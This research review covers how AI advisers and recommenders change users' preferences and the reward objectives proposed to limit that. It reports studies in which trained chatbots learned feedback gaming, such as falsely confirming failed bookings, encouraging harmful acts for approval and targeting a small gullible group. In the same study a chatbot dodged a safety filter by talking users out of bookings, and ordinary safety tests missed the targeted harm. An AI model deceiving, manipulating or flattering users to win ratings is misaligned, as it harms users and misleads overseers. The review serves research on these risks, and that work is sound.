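It is doubtful that people who take a chatbot's advice every day have stable preferences. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 US adults to write advice for people facing dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner would rather stay. Before writing, 150 of them discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The chatbots had instructions to support the person's reasoning without recommending an action or advocating any values. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary.

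On a questionnaire with a six-point scale, the chatbot users shifted towards personal interests relative to social ones by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than the readers did. The shift came mainly from values such as achievement and power. It had almost disappeared after the next task, which involved no chatbot. Using the chatbot also took a few minutes longer than reading the summary, which may explain some of the difference.

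The quick recovery is evidence of stability, although daily users might start their next conversation before an effect has faded. More worryingly, all three chatbots shifted people in the same direction, so consulting several might not cancel the effect. It is also unclear whether the influence was unmotivated. The instructions ruled out advocacy, but the models' earlier training may have rewarded answers that appeal to people's ambitions.

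Longer trials have found changes too. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) analyzes a ten-day trial in which people reflected on their careers for four days, either by talking with a GPT-4o agent or by using a journaling interface. Those who used the agent ended up less committed to their career plans. The agent may have unsettled good plans or helped people question bad ones, and such preferences are delicate because it is hard to tell which happened.

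*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a trial in which participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Before and after the trial, the researchers asked participants whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. They report that AI emotional support shifted preferences even when people had not chosen it. People who come to prefer the chatbot will probably consult it more, which could make a small side effect larger.

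*Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which few people adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with bad justifications. This resistance may protect people from poor arguments, but not from reasonable ones that always emphasize the same considerations. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) lists drift in values and goals as a long-term effect of chatbots that is observable only over developmental time, so even a 28-day trial could miss most of it.

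## Whose preferences count when advice changes them

A person who has grown fond of risk after a year of advice may be glad of the change, even if they would have objected to it a year ago. Someone still has to decide whether to judge the advice by the person's earlier preferences or their current ones. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore those instructions and help her order fast food. If training rewarded the assistant for Alice's later satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. She is then truly satisfied with a result that might have horrified her at the start.

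### A decision process in which the user changes

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process, in which what happens next depends only on the present state and action, and a single reward function scores every step. The dynamic-reward version that Carroll and colleagues propose adds a variable $\theta$ for the user's cognitive state, meaning everything about them that affects how they judge events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's action $a_t$ can change both the world $s$ and the user:

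$$(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}) \sim \mathcal{T}(\,\cdot \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t).$$

Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and any of these functions can score any step. For example, Alice in a health-conscious mood disagrees with Alice craving a burger about what the assistant should do during the craving. The model doesn't specify which reward function to use. The hard part is choosing an objective that does, since ordinary reinforcement learning can in principle optimize it once a developer has chosen it.

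Because $\theta$ includes beliefs, correcting a saver's mistake about inflation counts as changing their reward function. Carroll and colleagues would generally prefer to treat beliefs separately, but current methods for learning what people want don't distinguish preferences from beliefs, biases and passing moods.

They define influence by comparison with a policy of doing nothing, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$. A policy $\pi$ influences the user over $H$ steps if

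$$P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) \neq P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

The right-hand side describes natural preference change. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy under it influences the user. This definition is broader than that of an instrumental control incentive because it includes side effects. For example, a recommender may show a furious post only for its predicted clicks, but the post also makes the user angry.

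### The conspiracy theorist and the reluctant poet

In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original state. His two selves value the AI's actions like this:

| Bob's state | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
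| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob starts in his original state and the AI acts three times. The totals depend on which Bob does the scoring.

| Who scores each step | Nothing, three times | Conspiracy theories, three times |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at that step (real-time) | 30 | 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end (final) | 30 | 300 |
| Bob as he was at the start (initial) | 30 | −300 |
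| Bob as he would have been without the AI (natural change) | 30 | −300 |

Under real-time scoring, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist loses the AI 100 points on the first step but gains it 100 on each later one, so the AI does it. Final scoring ignores his original objection.

Carroll and colleagues use exactly the same numbers for Diana, who is lying tired on the couch, looking at her phone. Her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. Tired Diana hates being nudged, while energized Diana wants the nudges, even at times when she is tired. Many people would score the outcomes by Bob's original preferences but by Diana's later ones. Because the two cases are mathematically identical, no formula that uses only these numbers can give both answers.

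A defender of real-time scoring could reply that Bob's original self should have given the conspiracy theories a score low enough to outweigh all the happy steps that follow. But the conspiracy theorist he becomes could then raise his own scores, and neither self would have a reason to stop.

Real-time scoring can even select something that both selves reject. Suppose the original self gives 5 points to the AI doing nothing and 0 to influence, while the influenced self gives 25 and 20. Both prefer the AI to do nothing, which earns 15 points over three steps. Influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. This may not be absurd if the influenced person really is that much happier, but the influenced person could also just be scoring more generously. Carroll and colleagues think an AI should respect a preference on which both selves agree.

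The other main example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man called Derek has always wanted to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he doesn't pursue it. His AI assistant could motivate him to, but once he became a poet, he would dislike the life and score each step of it at −10.

Under initial scoring, the assistant turns Derek into a poet and keeps him one, because that is what he originally wanted. Natural-change scoring has the same result, since without the assistant Derek would have gone on longing to write. Neither score counts his misery as a poet. Real-time scoring does, so the assistant leaves him alone. Final scoring produces the strangest plan, in which the assistant encourages him until the last step and then stops, so that his old ambition returns before the scoring and he approves of his years as a poet.

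### Eight objectives between the two targets

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all. The table lists them from counterfactual to interventional and gives the best policy for Bob and Derek under each, assuming that Bob starts in his original state and the AI has at least three steps.

| Type | Objective | Whose preferences score each step | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Initial reward | The user's at the start | Do nothing | Encourage poetry |
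| Counterfactual | Natural-shifts reward | Those the user would have had by then without the AI | Do nothing | Encourage poetry |
| Counterfactual | Privileged reward | A standard the developer picks, such as informed preferences | Depends on the standard | Depends on the standard |
| Mixed | ParetoUD | Every standard the user could come to hold, each compared with silence | Do nothing | Do nothing |
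| Mixed | Constrained real-time reward | The user's at that step, but the AI may not alter their natural course | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| Interventional | Myopic reward | The user's at that step, looking one step ahead | Do nothing | Encourage poetry |
| Interventional | Real-time reward | The user's at that step, over all steps | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
| Interventional | Final reward | The user's at the end | Show conspiracy theories | Encourage poetry until the last step |

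The privileged standard should rank near the top only if the advice can't change it. A developer could also choose the conspiracy theorist's preferences, and advice optimized for them would turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

Optimizing initial or natural-shifts reward protects Bob but makes Derek miserable, and optimizing real-time reward does the reverse. Under ParetoUD and constrained real-time reward, the AI protects both men by doing nothing, which would also leave Diana on the couch.

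Existing systems roughly match several of these rows. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximize clicks over time resemble real-time reward. Training a reward model on a user's present preferences and then optimizing it over long conversations resembles initial reward. Path-specific objectives with a default policy resemble natural-shifts reward. The usual form of RLHF fits final reward if each word counts as a step, because the rater judges the whole answer after reading it. It fits myopic reward if each answer counts as a step, because training then optimizes only one step ahead.

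### How a counterfactual standard can trap people

Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer records his preferences. Initial reward is then highest if the AI shows him conspiracy theories at every step. If he somehow returns to his earlier state and wants them to stop, the AI converts him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Collecting his preferences again every few months may not help, because as long as the AI keeps him a conspiracy theorist, he will keep asking for conspiracy theories.

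A system can also lock people in by stopping them from trying anything new. Carroll and colleagues imagine a version of the video game *Overcooked* in which a person and a robot make soup together, and the person enjoys each job more the more they do it. At first the person enjoys only delivering plates. Putting an onion in a pot would improve the team's score, but the person would start to enjoy that job too and deliver fewer plates. A robot trained on initial reward therefore blocks the way to the pot. A robot trained on real-time reward instead blocks the plates until the person switches to adding onions, because each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so someone who enjoys adding onions has more to enjoy.

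Maximizing initial reward doesn't always preserve the initial preferences. In another example, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. The AI can frighten him about dehydration so that he aims for three. He then drinks two, as he originally wanted, but he is now anxious and still missing his target. He rated his situation −1 before the AI intervened and rates it −5 afterwards.

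Natural-shifts reward is meant to avoid lock-in by judging outcomes at each step by the preferences the person would have had by then without the AI. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, he would return to his original state after one step without the AI. Over three steps, the best plan is therefore to show him conspiracy theories once, while he still wants them, and then stop, which earns 100 + 10 + 10 = 120 points. But if the AI makes a new plan at every step from Bob's current state, he is always a conspiracy theorist who is one step away from recovering. The AI therefore shows him conspiracy theories every time, and he never recovers.

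Even without replanning, natural-shifts reward can favor harmful influence, as it does for Derek. The paper also describes users who enjoy clickbait at first, then lose faith in everything the site recommends. Had they seen only ordinary news, they would still be trusting enough to enjoy clickbait. Natural-shifts reward judges by those hypothetical preferences, so it favors showing them clickbait even after they have stopped enjoying it. The objective also doesn't reward an AI for helping someone develop better preferences than they would have reached alone.

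### Requiring improvement by every standard

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, avoids choosing between a person's selves. Let $EU_\theta(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ as scored throughout by $\theta$. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \text{ the user could reach}.$$

Among the policies that pass, ParetoUD accepts any that can't be improved by one standard without becoming worse by another. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor while undecided, Taylor as a cook and Taylor as a teacher all rank staying undecided last, so the AI may encourage either career.

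The requirement resembles the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's test for nudges, which requires the person to consider the nudge beneficial both before and after it. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein had suggested asking the person only afterwards, but a nudge that changes people's preferences can cause them to approve of it, just as final reward does with Bob.

The test permits only silence for Bob, because his original self objects to every conspiracy theory the AI might show him. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, expect it to often recommend inaction in real cases too. The savings adviser illustrates why. Judged by users' unaided preferences, the results of silence, explanation and hype are worth 50, 57 and 42. Suppose that, judged by the preferences hype creates, they are worth 40, 55 and 85. The explanation beats silence by both sets of preferences and hype doesn't, so ParetoUD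 permits only the explanation, which seems right. But suppose the adviser could also terrify people about markets, and a terrified user would value silence at 50 and the explanation at 45, because the explanation leads more people to buy the fund. ParetoUD would then rule out the explanation, even if the adviser would never terrify anyone.

A more persuasive adviser can change a user's preferences in more ways, and each resulting version of the user gets a veto. The developer could exclude preferences that only manipulation would produce, but would then have to define manipulation, which ParetoUD was meant to avoid.

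The test can also be too permissive. In the water example, it allows the AI to frighten the man, because every standard he could hold ranks drinking two units above drinking one, and none treats the change from a calm standard to an anxious one as bad. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a fuller model would let people express preferences about such changes directly.

### Does short-sighted training help?

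One apparently simple precaution is to shorten the planning horizon, the number of future steps whose rewards count during training. Carroll and colleagues identify three ways the horizon affects influence.

An AI adviser trained over a longer horizon can learn more kinds of influence. If it takes ten conversations to make a cautious saver reckless, a system trained on three-conversation episodes can never complete the process and be rewarded for it.

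A longer horizon can also make influence optimal. With real-time reward, showing Bob conspiracy theories yields a total of 0 over two steps, compared with 20 for doing nothing. Over three steps, it yields 100, compared with 30. The paper proves a general result for a finite, deterministic model with two possible reward functions, where influence permanently replaces the first with the second. If the long-run average reward after influence exceeds the best average available without it, then every optimal policy influences the user when the horizon is sufficiently long. The system gives up reward to change the person only once, so the gains from every later step eventually exceed that loss.

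But a longer horizon can also reveal harm that a shorter one misses. Clickbait gets the most engagement in the short term, but users later lose trust in the site. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. However, a longer horizon could also allow a recommender to discover addictive patterns of use that take weeks to establish.

These effects can combine so that influence is optimal only at intermediate horizons. In one constructed example, influence is impossible with a horizon of one step, possible but suboptimal with two to five, optimal with six to fifteen, and suboptimal again from sixteen on. A developer who tested that system only at three steps and at twenty would miss the problem.

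Training with a one-step horizon removes only influence that takes more than one step to work. Final reward still favours converting Bob in a single step, by 100 points to 10. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared simulated recommenders and found that a long-horizon one drove users' preferences towards a single spot, as did a short-sighted one to a lesser degree. Under random recommendations, preferences stayed more varied and drifted the other way.

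It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system optimizes. In 2016, YouTube recommended videos one at a time, but it chose each by its predicted effect on how long the user would keep watching in that session, including the effects of everything that followed. Carroll and colleagues show that repeatedly picking the option with the best predicted long-term result, recording what happens and retraining the predictor is a standard reinforcement learning procedure. If the predictions are accurate enough, it produces the same policy as long-horizon training. Real recommenders also filter and rearrange their suggestions, and their users keep changing, which may weaken the effect. A savings adviser that treats every session separately but learns from the user's rating a year later likewise has a horizon of a year.

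### What counts as doing nothing?

Unlike a chatbot, which can stay silent, a social media feed has to show something. Researchers studying whether algorithms amplify certain posts have used baselines including newest-first feeds, other recommenders, random posts and no platform at all. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as doing nothing, a choice they admit is somewhat arbitrary. If clickbait were the baseline, switching to news would count as influence.

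Most baselines also start from the user as they are now, including any taste for risk that earlier advice created. A company could instead use the preferences users would have if they had never had an adviser. But it would have to guess those preferences, and using them would override ones that some users now sincerely hold.

A single measurement of a user's taste for risk can't show whether that taste is growing, stable or fading. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) criticizes applications of AI alignment for relying on such snapshots and points out that data collected over time can show whether and how preferences change. To estimate how preferences change naturally, the developer would also need records of people without an adviser. As more people use AI, those who don't may become less typical of everyone else.

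When several advisers push the same choice, testing each one separately can miss their combined influence. Suppose a user has two savings apps and both hype the fund. If both apps were silent, 40% of such users would buy it, and if either or both hyped it, 90% would. Each developer compares purchases when its own app hypes the fund with purchases when its app is silent, and finds 90% in both cases because the other app is still hyping it. Both developers therefore measure no effect, although the two apps together raise the purchase rate by 50 percentage points.

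Companies don't have to coordinate for this to happen. The three chatbots that Rahman, Sadek and Desai tested all shifted people towards personal interests. Comparing against a baseline in which every adviser is silent would show the combined effect, but no single developer can produce that baseline by experimenting on its own product. An even wider baseline, which removes every outside influence on a person's values, has another problem because it removes a friend's good argument along with the advertisements.

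Users also influence one another. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) studies a population rather than a single user, and examines how the strength of alignment interacts with a changing environment, the pattern of social connections and differences between people. If a user's friends all take advice from the same chatbot, switching it off for that user alone doesn't show what the user would have wanted if the chatbot had never existed.

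The silent baseline is meant to protect people from the adviser, but silence can be harmful too. Suppose a user is about to send their savings to a fraudster they trust. Constrained real-time reward forbids a warning because it would change the user's beliefs, which are part of $\theta$. ParetoUD may also forbid it, since the self that still trusts the fraudster might score the warning below silence.

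### A budget for influence

Since some influence is unavoidable and some of it is welcome, a developer could limit the amount instead of forbidding it. The 2022 recommender paper took a step in this direction by defining "safe shifts", changes in preferences that the designers are willing to trust, and penalizing departures from them. The safe shifts could be no change at all, or the changes that occur under random recommendations. If $x_t$ is the item the user chooses at step $t$ under policy $\pi$, and $u_t$ is a list of numbers describing their preferences, the distance from the safe course is

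$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[x_t^{\top}u_t^{\pi} - x_t^{\top}u_t^{\text{safe}}\big].$$

The paper's measure is how much more the user values their choices than they would have with the safe preferences. In the simulation, the short-sighted recommender scored 40% worse on this measure than a recommender trained with the penalty, and the long-horizon recommender scored 35% worse than the short-sighted one. The penalized recommender still generated engagement.

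The formula detects systems that make people easier to please, but not systems that make people unhappy. For example, Derek scores his life as a poet at −10. His former self would have scored it higher, so Derek's distance from the safe course is negative.

Kanwal and Tran measure the change in preferences directly, whether or not the person ends up more satisfied. They compare the adviser's policy $\pi$ with a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

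$$\Delta_t = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big), \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T}\Delta_t \leq B, \qquad \Delta_t \leq \delta_{\max} \text{ for every } t.$$

$\theta_t$ represents only preferences, because the model treats beliefs separately, and $d$ is some measure of distance. $B$ is the total influence budget, and $\delta_{\max}$ caps the gap at any one time. The adviser tries to improve the user's well-being within these limits.

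Suppose the savings adviser's developer measures users' taste for risk on a scale of 0 to 100, once a month for a year. The explanation raises it by 3 points in the first month and has no further effect. Hype raises it by 2 points every month. Silence, the baseline, leaves it unchanged.

| | Gap after 1 month | Gap after 12 months | Total over 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate explanation | 3 | 3 | 36 |
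| Hype | 2 | 24 | 156 |

With a budget of 40 and a cap of 5, the explanation is acceptable, but hype is not, because the gap reaches 6 in the third month and exceeds the cap.

Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit how fast preferences change, but their formula limits how far preferences are from the baseline. Hype never moves anyone by more than 2 points in a month, which is less than the explanation does in its first month. To limit speed, the developer would have to cap how much the distance from the baseline grows each month.

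The total has a similar problem, because a lasting change counts toward the limit again every month. After 14 months the explanation's total would reach 42 and exceed the limit, even though it stopped changing anyone's preferences after the first month. An adviser could stay within the limit by teaching people things later, but the delay would hardly help them.

The formula also compares averages. If an adviser made half its users 15 points keener on risk and the other half 15 points more cautious, the average would stay the same and the adviser would use none of its budget. The dynamic-reward model's definition of influence compares whole distributions, so it would detect the split. A developer could correct the budget formula by measuring the distance between distributions before taking any average.

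A budget limits good influence as well as bad, so Kanwal and Tran combine it with other constraints. One is that the adviser must not be expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. That would rule out exaggerating the fund's risks, which the value version of the counterfactual target could reward. Another is that the user, by their final preferences, should not reject how things went. On its own, this constraint has the same weakness as final reward, because the adviser could change the user's preferences until they approve. The budget limits how far it can change them.

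The proposal is a sketch without experiments, and it leaves developers to choose the distance measure, the limits and the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention as the baseline in some settings and a human tutor in education. The choice of baseline can reverse what counts as influence. If the baseline is a good tutor who would have given a pupil a love of mathematics, an AI tutor that does the same counts as having no influence, while one that says nothing may count as having a lot.

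Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when someone's existing preferences reflect addiction, discrimination or violence. For a gambling addict, a developer could instead use a good counselor as the baseline. The limit would then allow the adviser to change the client about as much as the counselor would, and in the same direction. The developer would therefore be choosing what the client should come to want by choosing the counselor.

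## What models learn when users' reactions are the reward

The simplest interventional target is the user's immediate reaction, such as a click, a thumbs-up or a rating straight after the answer. Most products already record these reactions, and rewarding the adviser for them lets a developer avoid choosing a baseline. But the adviser can earn the same reward by giving useful advice, flattering the user, telling a lie the user hasn't discovered yet, or changing what the user wants.

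### A news feed that polarizes its readers

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a small news feed. It makes 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a reward for every click. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. Drawing on research into polarization, they assumed that seeing an article from the opposing side makes people more likely to click on articles from their own.

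With a left-wing user, the trained recommender used about the first quarter of the session to identify the user's side. In the second quarter it mostly recommended right-wing articles, which the user seldom clicked. In the second half it switched to left-wing articles, which the user now clicked more often than at the start. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it didn't use this polarizing strategy on centrists because their preferences didn't respond in this way.

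A much simpler rule got about as many clicks as the trained recommender. It recommended at random for the first ten steps, then stuck with whichever source had done best. The recommender therefore gained little by polarizing people on purpose, yet it learned to do so every time the researchers retrained it. Krueger and colleagues' recommenders had needed population-based training to learn to exploit changes in their users, but this one used an ordinary method that counts rewards over the whole session. The result shows that a system can discover an effect like polarization and use it without being told that it exists. It isn't evidence of how often real feeds polarize people, because the designers built polarization into the simulation.

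### Training a chatbot on thumbs up and thumbs down

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran a similar test on chatbots. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training, and repeated this cycle until its ratings stopped improving:

1. The chatbot talks to a batch of invented users, whose situations another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote in advance.
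2. A language model playing the user rates each answer from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs up, and the worst-rated sixteenth count as thumbs down.
4. Training makes the chatbot more likely to give answers like those with a thumbs up and less likely to give answers like those with a thumbs down.

All the ratings came from simulated users. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also served as the simulated user in three of the four settings. GPT-4o-mini was used in the setting about risky actions because Llama's reactions there weren't realistic enough.

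| Setting | Why the ratings mislead | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy: the user is tempted by something harmful, such as drinking or theft | The user likes to hear approval | Encourage it and leave out the consequences |
| Booking: the chatbot's booking tool fails | The user can't see the failure | Say that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| Risky actions: the user is unsure whether to try smoking, gambling or the like | Users who go ahead enjoy it, and rate the rest of the conversation more highly | Play down the dangers so that more users go ahead |
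| Politics: the user asks a question that reveals an opinion | The user likes agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before this training, the chatbot behaved well except in some of its advice on risky actions. Harmful behavior appeared within a few training cycles and grew more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit was thinking of taking medicine from work to sell. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and explained how to replace the stock so that nobody would notice.

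The conversations lasted only one or two replies, so a short planning horizon didn't prevent any of this. In exploratory runs with up to ten steps, training was unstable and the chatbot did not become much more harmful, but that may only be because the training method worked poorly on long conversations.

Williams and colleagues call what they observed feedback gaming and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to the user, such as new preferences. The distinction affects which remedies would work. An objective that ignores changes in preferences would still reward the false booking confirmation, which changes the user's beliefs. It also wouldn't protect the pharmacist, who wanted approval before the conversation began. Collecting the rating on the day of the flight would at least expose the lie about the booking.

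The researchers instructed the simulated users to give flawed ratings, so the experiment can't measure how common such ratings are. They also concede that some details are unrealistic, including a booking tool that consistently fails and harmful actions that lead to better feedback. The booking result seems to apply most readily to real products, because it requires only that people dislike bad news and can't see what the software did, and both are often true.

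### Harm aimed at one user in fifty

Many people would not give a high rating to a therapy chatbot that encouraged them to drink. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. "Gameable" users gave high ratings to harmful encouragement, and the others preferred sound advice. The chatbot received notes describing gameable users as gullible or easily convinced and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in that group while giving nearly everyone else sound advice.

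The savings adviser shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose 2% of its users are gullible and rate hype 5 out of 5, while the rest recognize it as hype and rate it 1. Both groups rate the accurate explanation 3.8.

| Policy | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Explain to everyone | 3.80 |
| Hype to everyone | 1.08 |
| Hype to gullible users, explain to the rest | 3.82 |

A developer watching the average rating would hardly notice a gain of 0.02 points. But each gullible user rates hype 1.2 points higher than the explanation, so training can teach the adviser to give those users hype if anything in the conversation helps identify them. With these ratings, hype has the higher expected rating whenever the chance that a user is gullible exceeds 70%.

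The notes might have made the chatbot's task too easy, so the researchers tried other clues, with equal numbers of gameable and other users. In one version, the only clue was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target the users who liked red, and it learned this faster than when the notes mentioned gullibility. The researchers suggest that calling someone gullible may prompt a safety-trained model to be more careful.

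In another version, gameable and non-gameable users began with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by how they reacted. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with non-gameable users. In that 20%, the chatbot had misjudged users who would have rated good advice more highly.

### Safeguards that hid the problem

Williams and colleagues found that adding standard safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harm, even when those examples made up 75% of the data.

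They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. They tested four versions of this filter, including one with a written set of principles and one that trained the chatbot against the rejected answers. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best everywhere.

In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. The chatbot instead learned to discourage people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter often missed this, although its instructions defined hiding an error from the user as deception. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that remained.

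Ordinary safety tests detected little of this behavior. The trained models often scored about the same as the original model on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and the model that targeted 2% of users showed no difference. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the scores but did not make the therapy chatbot much safer. A test of general questions will rarely include the kind of user who triggers the behavior.

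The researchers also asked a trained therapy chatbot to write out its reasoning before answering, which it had not done during training. It nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. The reasoning also quite often showed that it was willing to manipulate or deceive people, supposedly for their own benefit. It rarely gave a harmful motive without appealing to the user's well-being. It is unclear whether the written reasoning reflects how the model produced its answers.

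All of these models date from 2024, and the main one, the Llama model, is very small by current standards. The same harmful behavior emerged in three of Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which is more than three times the size of the Llama model. A current model would probably make a better filter than GPT-4o-mini. But a current chatbot would also be better at finding answers that please users and pass the filter, so the experiment doesn't show whether newer models would help the filter or the chatbot more.

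### The flattering version of GPT-4o

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 fits the simulated results, but the thumbs signal was one of several changes, including one to how the model used its memory of past conversations. OpenAI published no comparison with a version that differed only in the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much it contributed to the flattery.

According to OpenAI, the release went ahead because most tests, including the trial with users, gave good results, although some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. It was judging the model partly by users' immediate approval, which had also helped to train it, and a model that has learned to win approval will pass that check. OpenAI later promised to block releases over problems of this kind even when user trials look good.

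### How people rate conversations that may harm them

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. The four researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, call a conversation disempowering if it gives someone false beliefs, leads them to value judgments that aren't really their own, or leads them to act against their values. A transcript seldom reveals a person's true values or what they did next, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for such harm. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and another graded the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's.

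The most common severe category was potential for false beliefs, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. Claude seldom invented the false beliefs, and more often agreed emphatically with a suspicion the user already had, such as being under surveillance. The user then came back with a bigger suspicion.

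Some transcripts contained signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it. In another 0.018%, they had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a partner a message Claude had drafted, which they immediately regretted. These figures are probably too low, because many people who regret following advice never tell the chatbot.

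Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms had a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did conversations in which users had actually come to believe something false. The share was well below average in conversations where users had acted or made judgments against their own values.

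This is probably because people mark a chatbot down only for harm they notice. Someone who regrets sending a message knows the advice was bad, but someone who now believes a conspiracy theory thinks the chatbot helped them see the truth. A reward based on these ratings would discourage some of the harm that leads to regret and encourage harm that users never discover.

These ratings don't prove that the harmful content caused the higher approval. People who come to a chatbot for agreement may rate it generously whatever it says, and each rating covers a whole conversation. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to give similar users different answers and compare the ratings. But approval was higher in every subject area the researchers checked, so better ratings for conversations about relationships don't fully explain it.

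Moderate and severe potential also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released new models. The researchers can't say whether the models had changed, users had become more willing to confide in them, or different people had started leaving ratings.

### Does a preference model correct the ratings?

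Companies can replace raw ratings with scores from a preference model (another name for the reward model in RLHF) trained to judge answers by broader standards. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers.

The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers from a chatbot, for example by asking it to confirm a dubious claim. For each prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 32 answers, and another model judged which of them were disempowering. The researchers then drew some of the answers and kept the one the preference model scored highest. The more answers they drew, the more closely the one they kept reflected what the preference model favors, so they could get an idea of what training would encourage without training a model.

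Sampling more answers hardly changed how often the preference model's top choice was disempowering. A scorer that always avoided disempowering answers would have cut their share steeply, and one that always preferred them would have raised it. The preference model was a safer guide than users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tended to favour disempowering conversations, but it did little to reduce the problem on these prompts. The judge was inconsistent and sometimes graded two answers with the same advice differently because one added "but you know best". The prompts were also artificial, so the results are weak evidence about everyday conversations.

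### Hidden goals in experiments on people

Training a chatbot to exploit real people would be hard to justify ethically. Several experiments from 2026 instead instruct an already trained model to steer people towards a particular choice, then measure whether it succeeds. They show how much a model could gain by steering if its reward depended on people's choices, but they can't show that training would teach it to steer.

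In the largest study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India each faced a decision about public policy, investments or health supplements. One group read cards that argued for one side. The others talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had hidden instructions to argue for one side. Its instructions also called for manipulative techniques, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency, in some conversations and prohibited deception in the others.

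The researchers counted these techniques in replies on policy questions and found them in 30.3% of replies when the model had instructions to use them and 8.8% when it didn't. On these questions, both versions changed more minds than the cards did, but the two versions didn't differ significantly from each other. Both versions also did better than the cards on most measures in the investment task, where the manipulative version was better than the other at strengthening views that people already leaned towards, but not at reversing their views. The model was least persuasive about health, where one version did worse than the cards at strengthening existing views.

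These results suggest that an adviser penalized for manipulative phrases could stop using them and remain about as persuasive, so counting and penalizing such phrases may not make it safe. People who heard appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to adopt the model's position, so a reward for persuasion might remove those appeals without any penalty. That result is only a correlation, though, and the model may have used fear and guilt mainly on people who were already resisting it.

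### Steering that ratings do not detect

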